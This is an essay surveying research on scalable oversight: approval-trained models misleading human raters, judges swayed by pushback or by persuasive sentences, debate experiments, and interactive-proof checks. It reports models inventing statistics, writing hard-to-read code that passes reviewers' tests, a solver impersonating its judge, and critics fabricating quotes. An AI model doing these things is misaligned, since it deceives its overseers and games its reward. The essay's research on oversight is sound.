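The training had its largest effect on how people judged wrong answers. In the passage task, with a reward based on human judgments of similar arguments, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41% to 65%. With a reward based on people's general preferences between chatbots, the share rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Readers in the first of these experiments judged wrongly 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random between their two options.

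Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so neither group had become careless.

Before the extra training, the passage model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through its argument. Afterward it kept to one answer and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the reader cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The programming model's code became harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, which the model had learned to pass. One of its programs passed every test that its reviewer wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, and it was easier to read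 and its mistake was easier to find.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often, so rewarding approval caused the problem. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models. A detector that works on a model trained to deceive may therefore miss one that has only learned what people accept.

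These models are tiny by current standards and the reviewers had little time, so nobody should apply the percentages to current systems. But the incentive remains wherever developers train on approval. The reviewers also read one answer and gave a verdict, with no dispute, so the experiment can't show whether such training would teach a model to answer objections with "you have misunderstood".

### The same argument as a reply and side by side

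In many oversight schemes the judge is a weaker model, and people can test it on the same dispute many times. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked whether a model responds differently to an argument when it replies to something the model has just said. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, then found cases where two models' answers conflicted. The tested model was right in about half of these cases, and its challenger was right in the rest.

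The tested model then received the opposing answer in one of several ways. In some versions, a user gave it in the next message of the conversation. In another, the model got the question and both answers in a single new message and had to pick the more accurate one. This put the model in the position of an overseer who has given her opinion and is told that she is wrong.

These are averages across the eight models. The last column shows how often the models would be right afterward if exactly half their first answers were right and they otherwise kept those answers.

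| How the opposing answer arrived | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Right afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, in a new conversation | 31% | 56% | 62% |
| As a reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 61% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 61% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 59% |
| As a reply with the answer alone, in formal wording | 16% | 32% | 58% |

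The last two rows contain the same information, a single letter. The models changed their answers 24% of the time overall when the letter was given formally, but 84.5% of the time when it was given in the blunt sentence. Some models may have read "the answer should be C" as an instruction and obeyed it. This is hardly better for an overseer, since the verdict still changes without any new reason.

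The first two rows show a less dramatic difference. In 1,000 disagreements where the model starts out right half the time, judging side by side would save about 71 right answers that it would have given up in conversation, but would also keep about 54 wrong answers that it would have corrected. Accuracy therefore improves by less than two percentage points. The main effect is to make the judge harder to persuade, which is more useful to an overseer if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

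The models also varied a great deal. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80% of its right answers in conversation but 43% side by side. GPT-4.1 gave up 24% in conversation and 13% side by side. GPT-4o mini gave up more side by side (36%) than in conversation (27%). Anyone who plans to use a particular model as a judge therefore has to test that model.

The quality of the reasoning had some effect. Kim and Khashabi had another model score both sides' reasoning in 319 of these disputes on a 25-point scale. When the tested model changed its answer, the challenger's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher on average, and when it didn't, its own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher. But in every format, the models also often abandoned correct answers. When they did, they seldom apologized, and instead altered or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the new answer. An overseer who reads only such a judge's final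 explanation might not notice that it had changed its answer.

Disagreement can also make models less accurate even when it offers no alternative answer. Kim and Khashabi cite an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models' overall accuracy always fell after a challenge that contained no argument and didn't depend on the model's answer.

### Persuasion inside the answer

Side-by-side judging removes the pressure of a conversation, but the answers can still contain persuasive remarks. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, asked models to score solutions to math problems from 0 to 5. The solutions all contained deliberate errors. The researchers then added sentences that had no bearing on the mathematics, using seven techniques:

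- consistency, which suggests that the grader has approved similar reasoning before
- majority, which says that most people agree with the solution
- authority, which says that an expert has checked it
- identity, which says that a logical grader will naturally agree
- flattery, which praises the grader's expertise
- reciprocity, which asks the grader to reward the effort that went into the solution
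- pity, which mentions difficult circumstances

All 14 graders raised some scores in response. The paper gives detailed results for four of them on six sets of problems, or 24 comparisons for each technique. Reciprocity raised the average score in 23 and consistency in 22, but pity raised it in only 7. Combining two techniques worked better than using one. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant.

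But the changes were small. Where consistency raised a score, the average rise was 3.55%, or little more than a tenth of a point. The largest rise for a single technique among the four graders was 8%. Some techniques also lowered scores. When a solution included the claim that about 93% of people agreed with it, GPT-4o gave lower scores on all six sets of problems. A more serious weakness is that the graders gave these flawed solutions between about 2.6 and 4.4 points out of 5 before anyone tried to persuade them.

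Persuasion also had some effect when a grader compared two solutions. Hwang and colleagues tested one model on 100 pairs and added persuasive sentences to only one solution in each. When those sentences appealed to consistency, that solution's share of wins rose from 36% to 42%. The other solution's share hardly changed, so the extra wins came mostly from pairs that the grader had previously called a tie. Persuasion may matter most when the judge has no clear view.

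Warning the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step before giving a score tended to make the problem worse, because its reasoning incorporated the persuasive sentences. Removing such sentences before the judge sees them is therefore safer than telling it to disregard them.

Two of the seven techniques come close to claiming that the grader doesn't understand, though neither does so outright. An identity appeal, such as a statement that a logical grader will agree with the solution, implies that a grader who disagrees isn't logical. Flattery implies something similar more politely, by expressing confidence that the grader has the expertise to see why the method is right. Identity appeals raised scores in 20 of the 24 comparisons and flattery in 16. "You don't understand" makes the same point as a criticism. Graders might yield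 to it more readily, or they might lower the solution's score, as GPT-4o did in response to the claim about majority opinion.

### Taking obscurity for depth

People have a weakness of their own, which the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber describes in his essay *The Guru Effect* (2010). Obscure writing normally counts against the writer. But readers who already trust a writer expect the effort of understanding him to pay off. If they still can't follow him, they may conclude that his thought is too deep for them and admire him more because they haven't understood him. Other people's admiration strengthens the effect, since each admirer takes the others' admiration as evidence that the writer deserves it.

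Sperber's essay is an argument, not an experiment, but it comes closer to the incomprehension claim than any of these experiments do. His readers blame themselves for not understanding, while a system that makes the claim tells people that the fault is theirs. The claim should then work best on people who already think highly of the system, who also have the most reason to believe it. Someone who has seen a system solve a hundred problems that she couldn't has good reason to think its next baffling paragraph makes sense. But her bafflement shouldn't add to her confidence, because the paragraph would baffle her just as much if it were nonsense.

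Obscurity can also mislead a judge by making work hard to check. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the students couldn't follow the model's hard-to-read programs, so they relied on a check they could carry out, which the model had learned to pass. Nothing suggests that they found the programs profound.

### Judging the answer again

None of these experiments measured how judges respond when a system tells them that they don't understand. Kim and Khashabi tested pushback in general, Hwang and colleagues tested persuasive remarks in an answer that nobody had yet disputed, and Wen and colleagues tested single answers without any exchange. It would be easy to adapt Kim and Khashabi's method to test this directly. Half the replies would read "The answer is C", and the other half would read "You have misunderstood the question. The answer is C." If judges gave up more right answers in the second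 group, the claim that they had misunderstood would be the cause of the difference.

Even without that test, the evidence shows that changing how an argument is presented, but not its content, can change a model's verdict. An overseer stuck in a dispute can therefore get a fresh judgment of the answer. A human overseer can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the conversation, and if the overseer is a model, its operators can start a new copy.

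Suppose the judge in the floating-ice puzzle has argued with her adviser for ten messages. Her colleague, acting as a new judge, should get the question and two short statements: the adviser's reason for thinking the water level stays the same and the first judge's reason for thinking it falls. The colleague shouldn't learn who wrote which, or that one has accused the other of not understanding buoyancy. If the new judge is a model, it should see the pair in both orders, as in Hwang and colleagues' comparisons, because models can favor an answer for its position.

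The judge's summary has to keep the reasons and drop the remarks about people. This can be delicate when a remark contains a reason. "You are counting the bubble as if it pushed water aside" is about the judge, but she can turn it into a point about the ice by writing "the bubble adds almost no weight, so it displaces almost no water". "You don't understand buoyancy" gives no reason, so she can leave it out. If someone has measured how often the system is right when it says the judge doesn't understand, she can take that claim into account once, after the new verdict.

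The overseer also has to include whatever only she knows. In the fish tank example, a colleague who doesn't hear about the water stains will make the same mistake as the robot. She shouldn't write both statements alone, since she may put her own case better than the system's. She can ask the system to check the statement of its case, as long as it adds only reasons.

A fresh judge is not under the pressure of the conversation, but her knowledge is still limited. Invented statistics look the same to her as they did to the first judge, and she may find the same wrong answer convincing for the same reasons. If she agrees with the overseer, this shows that the objection can convince someone outside the argument, but both may share a misconception about ice. None of these studies compared the two presentations using human judges, so the evidence for this advice is stronger for model overseers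 than for people.

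## What debate experiments show about judges who know less than the debaters

Outside a debate, even a fresh judge hears from nobody who has a reason to contradict the system. Since 2022, several groups have measured how much an opponent helps judges who know less than the debaters. The results depend heavily on whether the judge lacks facts or ability.

### When the judge can't see the text

Kenton and colleagues recount that in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue and judge hard questions about long texts in debates of one and two turns. The debates didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't read the text if skilled people argued, but not if GPT-4 did.

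Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with models. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science fiction story and debated a question about it for three rounds. Each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The judge never saw the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked each quote as genuine or not. Consultants worked in the same way but could write twice as much per turn, so judges read about the same amount in both cases.

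Human judges who couldn't read the story answered 60% of the questions correctly with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Model judges in the same position got 48%, 54% and 76%. A model that could read the story got about 92%, so debate recovered 28 of the roughly 44 percentage points that model judges lost by not seeing it.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the systems were. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Both debaters benefited from being more persuasive, but the one with the right answer benefited more. The researchers suggest that models trained on human feedback are already good at defending right answers, so making a consultant more persuasive mainly improves its defense of wrong ones. An overseer who has a single adviser and can't tell when it is arguing for a wrong answer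 may therefore do worse as the adviser becomes more persuasive.

People who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who only read the transcript. When judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotes. In consultancies, the most common reason was that the judge hadn't gotten a dishonest consultant to reveal the important quotes. In a debate, a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't have to guess which quotes to ask for, because the opposing debater has read it and knows which ones to bring up.

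The judges' confidence also helped indicate whether they were right. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges gave debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

These results depend on the judge being able to trust the quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

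### When the judge can check a few facts

In a small experiment published in April 2026, a few fact-checks made judges perform worse. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one honest and one dishonest, debated 106 questions about three invented continents, each with a page-long description. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. It couldn't read the description, but it could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement.

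These are the shares of debates that the dishonest debater won:

| Fact-checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Smaller judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

With no checks, the larger judge was wrong in 6 of 318 debates. With two checks, it was wrong in 30. With 20 checks it made no mistakes, but that result comes from only 39 debates.

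The experiment's author read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them, and found two causes. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the checking model had contradicted a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The checking model should have answered that the text didn't address this, but it answered no, and the judge lost trust in the honest debater.

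In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge checked a statement by the dishonest debater, found it was true, and sided with that debater even though the statement was irrelevant to the question.

The author regards the larger judge's problem as mostly a fault in the design, and a better checking model would probably fix it. The smaller judge's mistake is harder to prevent, and people make it too. In the floating-ice puzzle, a dishonest adviser could tell a doubting judge to look up whether air escapes from a bubble when the ice around it melts. She would find that it does, and might then believe the adviser's false claim that the water level rises.

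### When the judge sees everything the debaters see

Hiding a text from the judge creates only an information gap. In some of Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo was both debater and judge, so the two differed only in what they had read.

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues also tested ability gaps. It used nine sets of questions. Three involved an article hidden from the judge. The other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, had nothing hidden. Gemini 1.5 Pro did most of the arguing, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

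Debate beat consultancy in all nine tasks, but these consultants were easy to beat because they had to defend a wrong answer half the time. It is harder to beat a judge who answers with no help. Debate did so when the article was hidden from the judge, although giving the judge the article worked at least as well. When nothing was hidden, debate helped a little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues suggest this may be partly because models get much more training in answering questions than in judging debates.

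Adding an opponent also helped judges when a system could choose which answer to defend. As a lone consultant, the system was equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, it persuaded judges a little less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. One system, the proposer, writes a program or solves a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A second system, the critic, decides for itself whether to agree and explains why. The judge then says whether the solution is correct. The study's consultancies leave out the critic. They are a fairer comparison than the earlier ones because neither system has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong.

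The researchers tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model arguing and a weaker one judging. They scored the judges on recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, weighted equally. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100. In the other two, it made no measurable difference.

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly stopped checking. For example, in consultancies, which have no critic, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise tended to summarize what the two sides had said. The two conditions either both held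 or both failed in every pair, so the experiment can't show which matters more. With only five pairs, it also can't establish a rule.

The judges who benefited did so mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. The critic could give them something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. These judges reached the same verdict with or without the later rounds of argument 94% to 99% of the time.

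This suggests a routine that takes little effort. When a system claims that an overseer has misunderstood a program, she can ask another strong model for one independent criticism of the program and check that criticism herself. If she can't check it and only weighs one model's claim against the other's, she is in the same position as gpt-oss-20B.

### Asking the systems to settle it themselves

A judge who can't follow an argument might do better if she didn't have to decide it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method adapted from human mediation. Two models that have given different answers to a question read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the specific point that explains their disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns, and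 a weaker judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

Jiang and colleagues took hard questions from graduate-level and expert exams and kept only the 620 where one of the two models was initially right and the other wrong. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for each pair of models.

| How the answer was chosen | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
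|---|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two consultants who don't see each other's arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| The stronger model's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Picking a debater at random would have been right half the time, so the judges learned almost nothing from these debates about which side to believe. Disagreement resolution did much better than debate overall. It helped most with the weakest judge, scoring an average of 6.3 points higher than debate in tests with the first pair. With stronger judges it scored about three points lower than debate, perhaps because those judges could learn something from the two sides' arguments.

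But the judge had very little effect on the result. The two models eventually agreed on almost every question, and in the cases that Jiang and colleagues counted, the judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The method is therefore about as accurate as the answers the two models agree on. An overseer who knew from past results which model was stronger could have done slightly better on average by taking its first answer and skipping the discussion, although the discussion did help for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2.

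The models also sometimes changed their minds for the worse. GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in 86% of its turns, and in 36% it moved from the right answer to the wrong one. If a stronger system can persuade its partner to drop a sound objection this easily, the overseer may never learn how good the objection was.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably, and say that debate would be just as vulnerable to a dishonest model. But debate seems safer against a dishonest model, at least for a judge who can follow some of the argument, because a dishonest debater can't stop its opponent from arguing back. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model only has to convince the other model that it has misunderstood, and then both tell the overseer that she is wrong.

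### Judges who already have an opinion

In most of these experiments the judge starts with no view of her own, whereas an overseer who is told she doesn't understand has already disagreed with the system. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the overseer's situation. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical masks. Each person answered once, took part in a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again.

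Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a consultant, who was randomly assigned a true or false position to defend, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

In 223 of the consultancies, the consultant argued against the person's first answer. These cases are the most instructive for an overseer facing one system that insists she is wrong. The person was right at first in 140 of them and gave up the right answer in 71. In the other 83, the person was wrong at first, and the consultant corrected the mistake in 62. People were therefore about one and a half times as likely to give way when the consultant was right as when the consultant was wrong. But because their first answers were right more often than wrong, slightly more than half of those who gave way (71 of 133) gave up a correct answer. Accuracy across the 223 consultancies fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

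Adding an opposing debater made people much less likely to abandon a right answer. Among those who had been least sure of it, 41% gave it up after a consultancy and 12% after a debate. Among the most confident, the figures were 27% and 13%. Debate had no clear effect on how often people corrected wrong answers.

Carro and colleagues also measured people's accuracy before and after debate or consultancy, using ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which means people were still wrong 42% of the time. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The debate group started lower, so the final figures are probably the better comparison, and they differ by about nine points.

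Combining the verdicts of several people who had read the same debate helped more. Weighting votes by each person's confidence raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another made almost no difference.

Model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is moderate. A judge close to the debaters has little to learn from them, and a very weak one can't evaluate what they say.

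People don't fit this explanation well, because the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest, yet they still benefited from debate. A simpler explanation, which Carro and colleagues also raise, is that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The model judges had probably met the relevant facts in training, while most of the people hadn't. So although Carro and colleagues set out to study differences in ability, their experiment with people partly tested a difference in information.

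Panels of model judges also discussed their verdicts with each other. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers about twice as often as wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels that mixed models from several companies, the pattern reversed, with minority judges giving up 11.1% of their right answers and 27.8% of their wrong ones. The judges in the mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the models themselves may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result gives an overseer another reason not to ask several copies of one model for a second opinion on whether she has misunderstood.

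### What an opponent can say about the judge's understanding

Suppose the dishonest adviser in the floating-ice puzzle argues that the water level rises. The judge objects that her glass of ice water has never overflowed, and the adviser says she doesn't understand buoyancy. In a debate, the opponent can reply that the judge has understood what matters, which is that the water level in her glass stayed the same and the adviser's theory can't explain why. The opponent can even agree that the judge's grasp of physics is weak and still point out that this doesn't make the adviser right.

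However, she would hear something similar if the adviser were honest. If she wrongly believes that the level falls, and her adviser correctly says that it stays the same, an opponent defending her answer will tell her that she has understood. When debaters have to take opposite sides, one always benefits from telling her that she is confused and the other from telling her that she isn't. Neither statement is evidence on its own, so she has to look at the reasons behind them. In the format Elasky and colleagues used, the critic could agree with the proposer, so its decision to side with the judge would be some evidence for her view, provided the critic is usually right.

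An opponent therefore helps if the judge can check or follow at least some of what it says, such as a verified quote or an input that breaks a program. If she can follow neither side, she has only two experts' conflicting claims about whether she is confused. The judges in Jiang and colleagues' debates were in a similar position and did no better than chance. Obfuscated arguments make things worse, because even the honest opponent can't say where the mistake is.

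How debaters present their arguments can also sway judges when there is an opponent. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic: heavy jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to influence how judges saw everything after it. Taken together, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The estimate for jargon was 7.2 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single tactic.

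Liu and colleagues made these debates by rewriting only one side's arguments, so the opponent never got to respond to the tactic. They also kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one model judge. A live opponent might reduce the effect by pointing the tactic out. People who correctly noticed which side was using a tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, although those who noticed may have been more careful readers. Speaking order mattered more than any tactic. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

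Training may teach debaters such tactics even if nobody asks for them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. When the researchers trained a critic alongside it, the solver didn't learn to do this, and its accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed there much longer.

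When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic learned to bluff. It made up quotations from the solver's work, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters. The judge was easily convinced. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate and refocused it on the mathematics, though the replies were also full of capitals and accusations. Later rounds had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, but those critics hadn't been trained with rewards for winning.

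None of these experiments tests the incomprehension claim on its own. The closest example is the false charge of misreading, which arose because it worked on a weak judge. But the critic aimed it at the other debater, not at the judge, and the researchers didn't measure its effect separately from the effects of the invented quotations and the capital letters. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that an opponent would help people keep a right answer when a system tells them they have misunderstood, but nobody has tested how many would still give it up.

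## Checking a claim without understanding the argument for it

An overseer who can't follow either side of an argument may still be able to test the claim itself. Suppose a system tells a color-blind overseer that two balls that look identical to her are different colors. She doubts it, and the system replies that she can't see the difference. This is true, and no explanation will change it. But she can hide the balls, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them to the system's camera again and ask it whether she swapped them.

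If the balls are different colors, the system can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, it can only guess, and the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024. After ten correct answers, she still can't see the difference, but she has good reason to believe there is one. She doesn't yet know that the difference is color, because a scratch on one ball would also let the system pass.

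### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little, and the verifier asks questions that the prover can't predict. By convention, the verifier must accept a true claim at least two thirds of the time when the prover is honest (completeness), and a false claim at most one third of the time whatever the prover does (soundness). Repeating the proof can make both kinds of error as rare as anyone likes.

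Soundness doesn't depend on the prover's motives, so the overseer doesn't have to decide whether the system is honest. In theory, a single prover can also settle any problem that two ideal debaters could settle without cross-examination. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs cover this whole class of problems, called PSPACE. But Shamir's prover may need far more computing power than any real system has, and his verifier is an algorithm that, unlike a human overseer, never gets tired or miscopies a number.

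### A protocol for a fallible person

Zhang and colleagues adapt interactive proofs to a person who makes mistakes and has limited time. In their main example, a system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer doesn't need to know how the system made the schedule. She can pick a speaker with two sessions, ask for both entries and compare the times with her own records. The review works like this:

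1. The claim and the records stay fixed. If the system revises its answer, a new review starts.
2. The overseer chooses a check for which she knows *q*, the highest chance that a false claim could pass if she carries out the check correctly.
3. The system supplies the details she asks for, and she carries out the check. If it fails, she rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, she multiplies her evidence, which starts at 1, by 1/*q̄*. Here *q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), where *c* is the lowest probability that she carries out the check correctly.
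5. She accepts once the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the risk of accepting a false claim that she is willing to take. For a risk of 5%, she needs evidence of 20. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects.

The overseer can also ask for clarification, which may help her decide what to check next. But the answers don't change her evidence, and each one uses up a round. The system's claim that she doesn't understand would therefore not count as evidence in this protocol, even if it were true.

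The first theorem covers false claims. Whatever strategy the system uses,

P(the evidence ever reaches 1/*δ*) ≤ *δ*

This holds because a false claim passes each check with probability at most *q̄*. Passing multiplies the evidence by 1/*q̄* and failing reduces it to zero, so on average the evidence never exceeds its starting value of 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. The overseer can stop whenever she likes without weakening this guarantee, as long as she accepts the claim only if the evidence reaches 20.

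The second theorem covers true claims from an honest system:

P(she accepts) ≥ *a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*<sub>K</sub>*c*<sub>K</sub>

Here *a* is the lowest probability that the system answers a question adequately, and *K* is the number of rounds a review without mistakes would take to reach the threshold. Each additional round can only lower this product.

### Freivalds' test

Rusins Freivalds published a test in 1977 that suits this protocol well. A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, you pair each row of the first with each column of the second, multiply the numbers in matching positions, and add the results. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A system says that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50.

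To test C without working out the whole product, the overseer tosses a coin for each column and keeps the columns that come up heads. Suppose she keeps both. She adds up the columns of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by this single column:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41  
3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If C were right, adding its columns together would give the same two numbers, but it gives 41 and 94. The overseer now knows the product is wrong, although she doesn't know which entry is wrong. She would have missed the error if only the first coin had come up heads, because the first column of C is correct. Two of the four possible results of the coin tosses reveal the error.

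If the product is wrong, the test catches it at least half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose one entry is wrong and she tosses the coin for its column last. Keeping that column changes the difference between the two totals for the entry's row by the amount of the error, so if the totals match without the column, they can't match with it. At most one result of that coin can therefore hide the error, even if other entries are wrong too. The system must commit to C before she tosses the coins, so it can't adjust C to pass.

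For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplication takes about 2 billion additions and multiplications, while one check takes about 4 million. An overseer who never made mistakes would accept a wrong product at most 3.1% of the time after five checks. If she gets 2% of checks wrong, and those mistakes always have the worst possible effect, the figures are:

| Number of checks | Wrong products accepted, at most | Right products accepted, at least |
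|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 67% |

Running ten checks instead of five makes her about 29 times less likely to accept a wrong product, but raises the share of correct products she rejects from about 10% to 18%.

The table also shows that after five checks, a right product is at least 26 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. An overseer who starts out 70% confident and needs odds of 20 to 1 (slightly more than 95% confidence) requires a likelihood ratio of only about 8.6. If she starts at 31%, she needs a ratio of about 45, which six checks provide.

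She could avoid many of the false rejections by repeating the arithmetic whenever a check fails. A correct product never produces a real mismatch, so if she gets the same mismatch again, the product is almost certainly wrong. The system may well be right when it says she has made an arithmetic mistake, and she can find out by redoing the sum. The protocol doesn't allow repeated calculations, so she would have to recalculate the guarantees.

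Zhang and colleagues compare five checks of a claimed product of two 20-by-20 matrices with multiplying the matrices directly, using the same total effort. They aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. They had no measurements of how often people make mistakes on either task, but with the error rates they assume, the five checks meet both targets, accepting 3.3% of false claims and 91.1% of true ones. Direct multiplication misses the first target because a person doing the whole calculation makes a mistake up to 6.2% of the time. If they assume that direct multiplication is half as demanding, it also meets both targets.

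### A conflict that touches only one requirement

The conference schedule is much harder to check this way. Suppose it has ten sessions and 100 requirements, and a single conflict violates one of them. A random check has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. For an overseer who carries out 90% of checks correctly and wants to keep her risk at 5%, Zhang and colleagues calculate that 332 checks must pass. If she has time for only 20, the protocol always rejects, even if the schedule is perfect. She would do better to go through all 100 requirements once.

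Freivalds' test works because one wrong number makes at least half of the possible checks fail. In the schedule, one conflict may make only one check in a hundred fail, just as a single flaw may affect only one step of a thousand-step argument. Many interactive proofs work by restating a claim so that an error anywhere shows up in a large share of the possible questions. People know how to do this for many mathematical claims, but not for most claims in ordinary language.

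If something the system said led the overseer to choose a check, she also can't give that check full weight, since the system might be steering her toward the sound parts of the schedule. In the debate experiments, a small model judged in favor of the dishonest debater after checking a true but irrelevant statement. Zhang and colleagues solve this by giving each round a fixed chance of being a random check. In the other rounds she can follow her suspicions, and which kind of question she is asking is hidden from the system. This requires many more checks when random checks are weak. If only a fifth of the rounds are random, the schedule needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

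### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations, without human participants, in which one language model defended an answer and another accepted it, rejected it or challenged its weakest part. The simulations show how well a model can judge answers when it can ask any question. They don't test the theorems, because the second model didn't use prescribed checks or an evidence threshold.

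The first set of simulations used 198 graduate-level science questions. The table shows how often the judging model accepted the first answer without the other model changing it. The last two rows come from 513 harder questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model defending the answer, and model judging it | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
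| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 (harder questions) | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro (harder questions) | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the science questions, Haiku was about 4.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as an incorrect one. On the harder questions the ratio fell to about 0.8, so its acceptance was no longer a reason to believe the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. An overseer who chooses her own questions could have the same problem, and she might not be able to tell from the conversation.

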